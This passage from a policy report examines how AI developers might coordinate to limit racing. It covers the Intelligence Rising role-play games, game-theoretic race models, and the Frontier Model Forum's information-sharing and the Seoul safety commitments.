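| Light-Touch | Company executives and boards, with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
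| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow one another's projects by threatening to sabotage them | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Company coordination matters most in the Light-Touch future, which Barnett and Scher consider close to the present and unlikely to last. Their list of about 400 open research questions includes how companies could coordinate to reduce racing or share safety research "without government involvement", and whether antitrust law is a concern.

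They do list ways to reduce racing between companies while the government stays largely uninvolved. Companies could take some of these measures without a government, such as adopting common safety standards, showing one another that they are complying, or agreeing to share profits so that there is less to gain from winning. Others, including inspections, a limit on the number of firms and central allocation of computing power, need a government. The measures companies could take themselves are weakest on enforcement. A company that stopped sharing its profits would face at most a lawsuit from its competitors, and only if the agreement was a legal contract.

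The ratings don't show how much safer the Light-Touch future would be if companies coordinated, because Barnett and Scher count corporate racing as one of its drawbacks. They would probably say it wouldn't be much safer. They argue that an international agreement can't yet ban misaligned AI while allowing other progress, because existing methods can't reliably tell the two apart. A standard written by companies would have the same problem, although it could still cover things people can check, such as how well a developer protects its models from theft.

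### How Intelligence Rising works

In both sets of scenarios, the authors decide how companies respond to one another. In a role-playing game, players with rivals make that decision. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, surveyed ways of imagining the future of AI, from novels to expert surveys, and argued that realistic role-play was getting too little attention. That conclusion led to Intelligence Rising. Avin also noted that a role-play depends heavily on the participants' expertise and the facilitator's skill.

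The game grew out of unstructured exercises at Oxford and Cambridge that began in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the structured version, which dates from 2019. It usually has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Players take roles such as elected officials and their AI advisers, or chief executives and their teams, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where much of the work took place.

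Each turn, a team divides its research effort across a "technology tree", a chart that shows which advances depend on which others and what applications they allow. It also chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything a government or company might do. The limit forces teams to prioritize. Teams commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and a facilitator then resolves all the actions at once, using dice. The outcome depends partly on each team's budget and on its scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power.

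Suppose the two company teams agree to let outsiders test their next models. Setting up the testing might use one of each team's two policy actions. When the teams commit their actions, neither can see whether the other has kept the agreement or used the turn to get ahead. A team that keeps the agreement could find at the end of the turn that the other did not.

### What happened in 43 games

The published analysis covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. An expert in elicitation, or structured questioning, asked three senior facilitators what they had learned, so words like "few" and "often" in the findings reflect the facilitators' impressions.

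The technology companies generally raced one another. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list international agreements among the game's recurring themes, but in the preprint, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report that agreements were few and defections common. No team delayed deploying a system because of safety concerns. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system.

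The facilitators also concluded that good outcomes almost always needed coordination, among companies as well as among nations. This suggests that neither kind is enough alone, and so that company coordination can't replace agreement between states. If companies hold back while their governments race, a government might push its own company forward or attack a rival country's company. If governments agree while companies race, the companies might tell officials what the officials want to hear.

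In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Gruetzemacher described some circumstances that favored or hindered cooperation in the game. Race conditions are very sensitive to who holds power in the United States, and players can sometimes still prioritize safety when they treat it as part of national security. This fits the "Diplomacy" scenario, in which the White House acts only after a security breach.

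### What the games can establish

The claim that good outcomes need coordination does not imply that coordination produces good outcomes. As an invented example, suppose that 5 of the 43 games had ended well, 4 of them with coordination, and that 8 other games had coordination but ended badly. Only 4 of the 12 games with coordination would then have ended well, which is still far better than 1 of the 31 without it. The facilitators' conclusion is compatible with many other sets of numbers.

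The finding may also partly reflect the facilitators' beliefs. Facilitators resolve the teams' actions, so they influence whether a hastily deployed system causes a disaster. A facilitator who believes that racing is dangerous will tend to make it dangerous in the game, and the results will then seem to confirm that belief. Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They discuss facilitator bias. They were also analyzing their own experience of a game that some of them had built.

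The players' behavior is better evidence, because a facilitator can decide what happens after a team breaks an agreement but doesn't make the team break it. The rules may still encourage defection. Secret, simultaneous choices make promises hard to check, and the technology tree lets teams see who is winning. The game also ends after a few hours, so a team that betrays its partner in the last turn never has to deal with that partner again. Real companies expect to compete in the same market for years, though a company that thought it was about to build a decisive system might reason like a team in the last turn.

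The choice of teams also affects which agreements are possible. Axios describes a typical lineup as China, the United States, OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In that lineup, the only possible agreement between companies is between an American and a Chinese one, and the rivalry between their governments complicates it from the start. Two American companies can agree on a standard only if the organizers choose them as the two companies or add a third, as they sometimes do with Google when there are enough players. The games may therefore provide less evidence about coordination among American developers than one would expect from the total of 43.

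The Cambridge center describes the game as a training workshop for "present and future decision-makers", but nothing in the rules requires the person playing a chief executive to have run a company. People who give up half a day for a workshop on AI risk probably worry about it more than most, which makes it more striking that so few cooperated. But people tend to play games to win, and a player who orders a military strike doesn't have to live with the consequences. Some players were also distracted. The early games must have been online, since in-person play resumed only in 2022, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that online players tend to lose interest or start answering email.

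For these reasons the games can show what might happen but not how often it would. They are repeated runs of one design under a small group of facilitators, so a rule or habit that discourages delay would affect all of them. If they were a random sample of possible futures, 43 games without a safety delay would be strong evidence that such delays are rare. Even if each game had only a 7 percent chance of one, the probability of seeing none in 43 would be about 4 percent (0.93⁴³ ≈ 0.04). In the "Diplomacy" scenario, FrontierAI delays a release for safety because a government body has already tested the model and asked for more time. Perhaps players would delay more often if the game included a tester like that.

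### Later games, and a better experiment

People have continued to play Intelligence Rising and games like it. The 75-minute documentary *Intelligence Rising* (listed by Labocine, 2026) follows the historian Yuval Harari and leaders from the EU, China and the US through an AI war game. In March 2025 Gruetzemacher hoped to run Intelligence Rising for officials in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration.

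At SXSW London in June 2026, staff from Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency joined Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity behind Intelligence Rising, to present a newer game. The festival's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes the game as a simulation of the next five years of AI in science, so it deals only indirectly with safety standards. The event shows that a frontier developer is willing to help present such games, and the company's staff could supply the inside knowledge of companies that the think tank's review panel mostly lacked.

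Contrary Research has a game for five teams set in a world based on AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Teams negotiate and then submit their decisions privately. There are no dice, and an AI system replaces the human facilitator, which would make it cheaper to run many games. Facilitator bias would remain, because the AI system decides what happens when a company cuts corners, and its answer will depend on its training and instructions. The game's description gives rules but no results.

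Testing what makes companies cooperate would take a different kind of study. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe an "alternative conditions" game, a policy game that varies the setting to see how players' decisions change. Organizers could run Intelligence Rising with and without a permanent outside tester, or with and without a penalty for leaving an agreement, and randomly assign groups to each version.

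The study would need to be large. If companies kept a safety agreement in 20 percent of games under the usual rules and 50 percent under the new ones, researchers would need about 36 games of each kind, by the standard formula, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Those 72 games would take well over 300 hours of play, and the facilitators ran 43 games in four years. Even then, the result would describe how players respond to the rule, and real executives might respond differently.

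## Mathematical models of a race between developers

The records of Intelligence Rising don't show exactly what each team stood to gain by keeping or breaking an agreement. A mathematical model of a race specifies every gain and loss, so a reader can change one and calculate the effect on safety. The developers in these models are much simpler than real companies, and several of the best-known results depend on those simplifications.

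### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has four quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **μ** (mu) is the range of capability. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
- **s** is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
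- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams, and 0 if there is a disaster. Cutting safety can raise a score by at most 1, so when the maximum possible capability, μ, is large, the more capable team usually wins and teams gain little by taking risks.

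Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, there are two effects:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success, worth s(1 − e), with its own, worth s. The difference is se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
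2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the chance of disaster is now higher by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

A team gains by cutting safety as long as se/μ is greater than 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, at s = μ/(ne). Safety can't exceed 1, so the full result is s = min(1, μ/(ne)), which matches the formula in the paper. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

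| Teams | Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Safety level (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

All the teams would be better off if they could agree on more safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model for companies and gives a formula for the expected payoff. By that formula, two teams with e = 1 each expect 0.25 in equilibrium but would each expect 0.5 if both were completely safe.

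But each team would gain by breaking an agreement to be completely safe. If one team dropped to 80 percent safety while its rival stayed at 100, it would win 68 percent of the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.544, compared with 0.5 if it kept the agreement. The rival would then do best by cutting to just under 70 percent, and the teams would keep undercutting each other until both reached 50.

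Enmity and the number of teams are the easiest quantities to change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technologies, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. A windfall clause, under which a company promises in advance to share much of any extraordinary profit, would narrow the gap between winning and losing. Halving enmity removes the danger in the two-team example, but with five teams it only reduces the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent.

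### How information can raise the danger

If every team knows every other team's capability, the equilibrium depends on the strongest team's lead over the second strongest, Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Cutting safety is not worthwhile if s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), or equivalently if s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

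A leader with e = 1 and a lead of 0.6 can therefore maintain a safety level of 0.6, but with a lead of 0.1 it can maintain only 0.1. When μ = 1, the average lead between two teams is one third, so the chance of disaster is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when neither team has any information.

In a third version of the model, each team knows only its own capability. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it is unlikely to win otherwise. These are the chances of disaster with two teams:

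| | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but the order of the other two columns varies. Public information is dangerous when two teams learn from it that they are nearly level, and helpful when a weak team learns that it has no chance of winning.

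The second effect is more common if luck plays a part. In Armstrong's model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes winning a matter of probability and adds a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. In this model, publishing teams' capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private when m is below about 6, and riskier only when m is above that. At m = 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65 percent of the time, and a team with a 0.5 advantage wins about 95 percent of the time.

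These results concern information about who is ahead, so they don't show that all sharing between companies is dangerous. A company could share a method for testing whether a model helps with bioweapons without revealing how far along its next model is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

### Two games with different remedies

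The unstable agreement in Armstrong's model is a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, but one may doubt the other and defect as a precaution.

The race model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) can produce either game. Two developers compete over about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. Following safety precautions costs 1 per round. A developer that ignores them avoids this cost and works 1.5 times as fast, but it may have a disaster and lose everything it has gained. The developers also share a market worth 4 per round, in proportion to their speed.

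If both developers are safe, they split the prize and the market, and each gets 50 + 2 − 1 = 51 per round. If only one is unsafe, it finishes sooner and takes the whole prize, and would get 152.4 per round without disasters. The tables show each developer's expected payoff per round, with the row player's first.

With a 50 percent risk of disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
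|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51, 51 | 0.6, 76.2 |
| **Unsafe** | 76.2, 0.6 | 38.5, 38.5 |

With a 75 percent risk, it is an assurance game:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51, 51 | 0.6, 38.1 |
| **Unsafe** | 38.1, 0.6 | 19.3, 19.3 |

At a 50 percent risk, a developer that is certain its rival will be safe still gains by being unsafe (76.2 against 51). Trust isn't enough, so something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine of more than 25.2 per round. At 75 percent, the same developer does better by being safe (51 against 38.1), so trust is enough. With these numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at risks from about 34 to 67 percent. At lower risks, both developers are better off if both are unsafe, and from 67 to almost 100 percent it is an assurance game.

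Writers who describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma are implicitly making a claim about how dangerous AI is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. A country that cared only about this quantity would always race, because the formula has no term for a catastrophe that hits both sides. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, lets readers enter their own estimate of the probability of doom, which is one of the numbers that determine whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

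Some executives have described preferences that fit an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes remarks that two chief executives made in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors were certain to join it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better. These statements are weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe it was willing to pause.

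### Five factors that make cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, wrote about companies specifically, and all three worked at OpenAI at the time. They count a company as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Suppose that a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p. It should cooperate if

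p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only its rival does, and d if neither does. Each of the five factors in the paper changes one of these quantities:

1. **High trust** means a higher p.
2. **Shared upside** means a higher a. Customers who pay more for safe products provide this.
3. **Low exposure** means that cooperating alone costs less, which raises b.
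4. **Low advantage** means a lower c. Legal liability for accidents reduces what a company gains by cutting corners.
5. **Shared downside** means a lower d, for instance because unsafe development by everyone would bring a disaster or harsh regulation.

In the 75 percent table, a is 51, b is 0.6, c is 38.1 and d is 19.3, so a company should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is at least 59 percent likely to do so. Reducing exposure lowers this threshold. If a government contract guaranteed the safe company 10 per round even when its rival undercut it, the threshold would fall to 42 percent. In the 50 percent table, no value of p is high enough unless the other factors make a greater than c.

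The factors also affect one another. When a company becomes more transparent about its conduct, its rivals have a reason to trust it and cooperate, which gives it a reason to trust them. Distrust can reinforce itself in the same way. Askell and colleagues point out that close competitors have more to gain by defecting, which fits Armstrong's finding about narrow leads.

They apply the factors to OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI first, and to help it instead. In Armstrong's model, a company that kept such a promise would reduce its enmity toward that rival almost to zero.

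A single payoff table treats the race as one decision, but companies interact repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation and the promise of future cooperation can make defecting unattractive, which makes the game more like an assurance game. Askell and colleagues therefore think one-shot examples are probably too pessimistic. However, they note that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a single game, since a betrayed company would have little time to respond.

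### Voluntary commitments with a penalty

Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory to study what happens if developers can promise one another to be safe and accept punishment for breaking the promise. In their model, 100 developers race in pairs. Rather than calculating the best strategy, a developer sometimes compares its results with another's and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if that strategy earned more. Occasionally a developer switches strategy at random. The researchers then calculate what share of the time the population spends using each strategy.

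Without commitments, there are only two strategies, always safe and always unsafe. When an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast, the results fall into three zones:

- If the risk of disaster is below about 33 percent, unsafe development spreads, and developers earn more from it collectively.
- If the risk is between about 33 and 78 percent, unsafe development still spreads, but the developers would all be better off being safe.
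- If the risk is above about 78 percent, safe development spreads.

At the upper boundary, a risk of 78 percent, a developer should choose the safe strategy if it thinks its rival is at least about 50 percent likely to do the same. At lower risks, it needs to be more confident in its rival, and in a population of imitators the unsafe strategy has the advantage.

The commitment model adds an agreement that developers can sign before each race. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. A developer can stay out and be either safe or unsafe, or it can sign and either keep its promise or cheat. The most important strategy is to sign, be safe with anyone who also signs, be unsafe with anyone who doesn't, and punish cheats. A punished developer loses 1 unit of speed, which slows a cheat from 1.5 to 0.5. Punishing also slows the punisher.

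At a risk of 50 percent, two developers that sign and keep their promises each earn 51 per round, less any cost of making the commitment. If either developer openly refuses to sign, each earns 38.5, because a signer also ignores safety when it meets a refuser. Signing therefore does at least as well as refusing against either opponent, and it spreads. At a risk of 20 percent, two unsafe developers would each earn 61.6, so refusing does better and goes unpunished.

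The commitments can therefore work better than either having no rule or punishing all unsafe behavior. Without a rule, developers ignore safety throughout the middle zone. Effective penalties for all unsafe behavior also suppress risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where developers would collectively gain from it. A regulator could avoid that mistake only by knowing the risk in advance. Voluntary commitments don't require this knowledge, because developers sign only when they benefit from being safe together.

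The penalty has to slow the cheat much more than it slows the punisher. If punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 units of speed, from 1 to 0.7, the punisher still beats a cheat moving at 0.5. If it slows the punisher by 1 unit, the punisher stops and the cheat reaches the prize, so some cheats survive. Han and colleagues found similar results when an outside institution imposed the penalty, so in this model an international body could punish cheats in place of the companies. Cutting the institution's penalty from 1 unit of speed to 0.5 reduced over-regulation at low risk but gave weaker results in the middle zone. This report discusses the penalties that real bodies can impose where it covers the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

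The claim about over-regulation depends on whom a disaster harms. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the underlying model, states that a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's gains but does not harm its rival or the public. In Armstrong's model, a disaster harms everyone. If disasters in Han's model also harmed the public, a 30 percent chance of one would hardly be acceptable in exchange for faster innovation, and the zone in which a general rule does damage would shrink or disappear.

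The assumption that developers learn by imitation is also questionable. Developers in the model can learn that unsafe strategies do badly because the results are averaged over many races, including those that end in disaster. Real companies could learn this way from small accidents, but not from a catastrophe that ended the race for everyone.

### Races without a finish line

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, and one of them wins. Askell and colleagues think companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, which nobody wins outright. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such a race between two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1.

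While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster occurs, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

If the risk per unit of time is a constant, λ, above the threshold, there are two cutoffs:

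- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms always race. Racing increases their speed by 1 − g, and when both speed up, each one's profits grow by α − β for every extra unit of capability. This gain outweighs the risk, so the firms themselves prefer racing.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. Even if its rival always races, a firm does better by slowing down for a while.
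- Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, the race resembles an assurance game, and a leader can lose little by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. In one example from this range, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. The loss is about 1.5 percent, which is enough to make racing the better choice. If safety progresses faster, pacing becomes possible at much lower levels of risk, with the cutoffs falling to 0.1 and 0.2 when g = 0.9.

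Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms can sustain pacing without a government when both prefer it to racing. Each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever if the other stops, much as some developers' safety frameworks let them relax their rules if rivals relax theirs. The threat works because each firm can see and respond to the other's moves, unlike the teams in Armstrong's model.

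This result supports the view that company coordination might work without an agreement between states, but only within limits. Below the lower cutoff, the firms have no shared interest in slowing down, even if the public wants them to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms' only loss from a disaster is their own profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to other people.

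Developers have reasons to hurry besides rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into three parts: firms discount the future, ignore the risk they impose on others, and compete for a prize. An agreement among companies could weaken the competition for the prize and make members account for the risk they impose on one another, but it would not reduce their impatience or make them account for the risk to people outside the agreement.

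Safety research may also need time more than money. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing gives researchers less time at each level of capability to use AI systems of that level to make progress on safety. Two companies could therefore end up less safe by developing faster, even if neither cut its safety budget.

### Unequal developers

In Armstrong's model, teams can differ in capability but all have the same enmity, and in Han's model, developers are identical. Real developers differ in money, computing power and attitude to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. An agreement between a leader and a laggard may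 therefore be more fragile than models of identical developers suggest, with the laggard more likely to leave.

How much the laggard matters depends partly on whether it can use its technology. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, a laggard that is not very capable, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a case where the loser's precautions also affect the danger to everyone, for example because both sides run tests that could go wrong. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because it bears the full burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. With two sides, μ = 1, maximum enmity, no information and a race that the side with the higher score always wins, the safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if both contribute equally to the danger.

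*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects building the technology to leave it worse off, because it expects that a rival would otherwise build it. Under some conditions, mergers or mechanisms that let firms commit themselves can improve the outcome. These results are hard to reconcile with competition policy, which normally treats more competitors as better for the public.

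### Safety that rivals can't see

The tables and the threat of renewed racing assume that a company can tell whether its rival is keeping its promises. But a company's internal models may be well ahead of its released ones. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival can react. If full speed is one unit of capability per year and safety advances at half that speed, a six-month lag allows a secret lead of a quarter of a unit.

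When the risk is in the middle range, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. Firms therefore have a reason to let outsiders observe their internal progress, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators from an organization such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Information about rivals makes the race safer in their model because firms can use it to respond to a broken promise. In Armstrong's model, it can make the race more dangerous because teams can only use it to judge how much safety to give up.

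Better monitoring can also discourage firms from stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is irreversible, and each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either both stop at once or race to disaster. At these levels, faster detection at first makes stopping less stable. Each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so both may wait. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

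Where formal monitoring is missing, the risk of exposure by customers or journalists might deter companies from neglecting safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), unsafe developers have some probability of being found out, in which case customers reject their products. Losing customers would be a weak deterrent with the numbers in Han's model, where the market is worth 4 per round and the prize averages 100. It would matter much more to a company that depended on its current sales than to one that expected to dominate the industry.

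Developers in Han's model can sign a commitment before every race, but *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that direct deals between AI labs are rare and currently unprofitable. A deal would be costly because the labs would have to settle how to share intellectual property and gains, write a contract without revealing sensitive information before signing it, and set up ways to verify each other's compliance. Having only a few labs makes it easier to find partners and notice violations, but it doesn't eliminate these costs.

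## The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

Rival AI developers had made two voluntary arrangements by mid-2024, though such deals may be rare. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety and security, in July 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The Forum is small, and its members exchange sensitive information. The Seoul signatories are a larger and more varied group, and each promised to write its own rules.

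### What the Forum's members share

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, and it still had six members in June 2026. That month its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum had set up a channel for sharing information about threats and allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit with a policy against lobbying. All six members are American, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer belongs.

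By spring 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had working groups on biology, cybersecurity, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. It had published briefs on how to set thresholds in a safety framework and how to report biological test results. A longer report covers capability assessments, the tests developers run to see whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. These documents give the companies a common vocabulary, but members don't have to follow them.

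Working groups like these match the "moderate" condition in the model by Kilian and colleagues. The Forum hasn't produced the third-party standards that the "strengthen" condition requires. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The most concrete thing the members have agreed on is what to tell one another. In March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all of them signed an agreement that covers:

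- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from)
- threats, meaning people who try to steal or manipulate models, and the methods they use
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. The scope is deliberately narrow and centers on risks to national security and public safety.

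Jailbreaks are the easiest of these to share. If Anthropic's staff find a trick that defeats the filters on several companies' models, Anthropic loses very little by telling Google, and the warning may prevent an accident that would damage the whole industry. The Forum had already arranged such warnings before the agreement, when Anthropic published research on jailbreaks. Information about capabilities is harder to share. A company that reports a new and dangerous ability also shows its rivals how far its research has progressed, and in some of the race models that knowledge makes everyone less careful. Members are not obliged to report, so a company that kept such a discovery to itself would not be breaking the agreement.

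In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used this information sharing to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which a legitimate scientist and an attacker might both send. The update gave no figures, so an outsider can't tell whether six companies contribute equally or one contributes most of the information. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

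The law limits what members can tell one another. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) also argued for clearer protections, and described developers briefing officials informally about a new capability or early test results.

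Some of the sharing also protects revenue. In April 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began using the Forum to exchange information about rivals who copy their models through distillation, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, and it lets a competitor build a similar system much more cheaply. Meserole opposed distillation that breaks a provider's terms on safety grounds, because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. Both motives can be genuine, but the companies cooperated readily on a problem where safety and profit both favored cooperation. A standard that required members to delay their own products would be a much harder test.

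### The promises made at Seoul

The first 16 signatories included most of the leading American developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, the Chinese company Zhipu, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu had therefore made the same promise as its American rivals, which has never happened through the Forum. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the total had risen to 20 by February 2025.

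Each company promised to assess its models' risks throughout their life cycle, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what it would do as a model approached those thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that companies would not develop or deploy a system at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. They were to publish safety frameworks covering these commitments before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

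In the Seoul commitments, each company agreed to write its own rules. Nobody approves the risk thresholds a company sets, so it could keep its word by setting them so high that no model it planned to build would reach them. No inspector checks whether a company has crossed its own threshold, and a company that ignores one suffers only some damage to its reputation.

The deadline had an effect. Anthropic had published a framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. The coding company Magic and South Korea's Naver followed in summer 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or as the Paris summit opened. xAI released a draft at the same time and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

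At some point between May 2025 and February 2026, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 developers with published frameworks. They made up 12 of the 20 signatories, or 10 of the original 16. The original signatories missing from the list, months after the deadline, were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Nearly all of the most advanced developers had published a framework, so the count understates how much of the frontier was covered.

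Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and the dispute lapsed because there was no one to rule on it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked panels of experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. The grades cover much more than the Seoul commitments, including governance and present-day harms.

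| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | not graded | D− |

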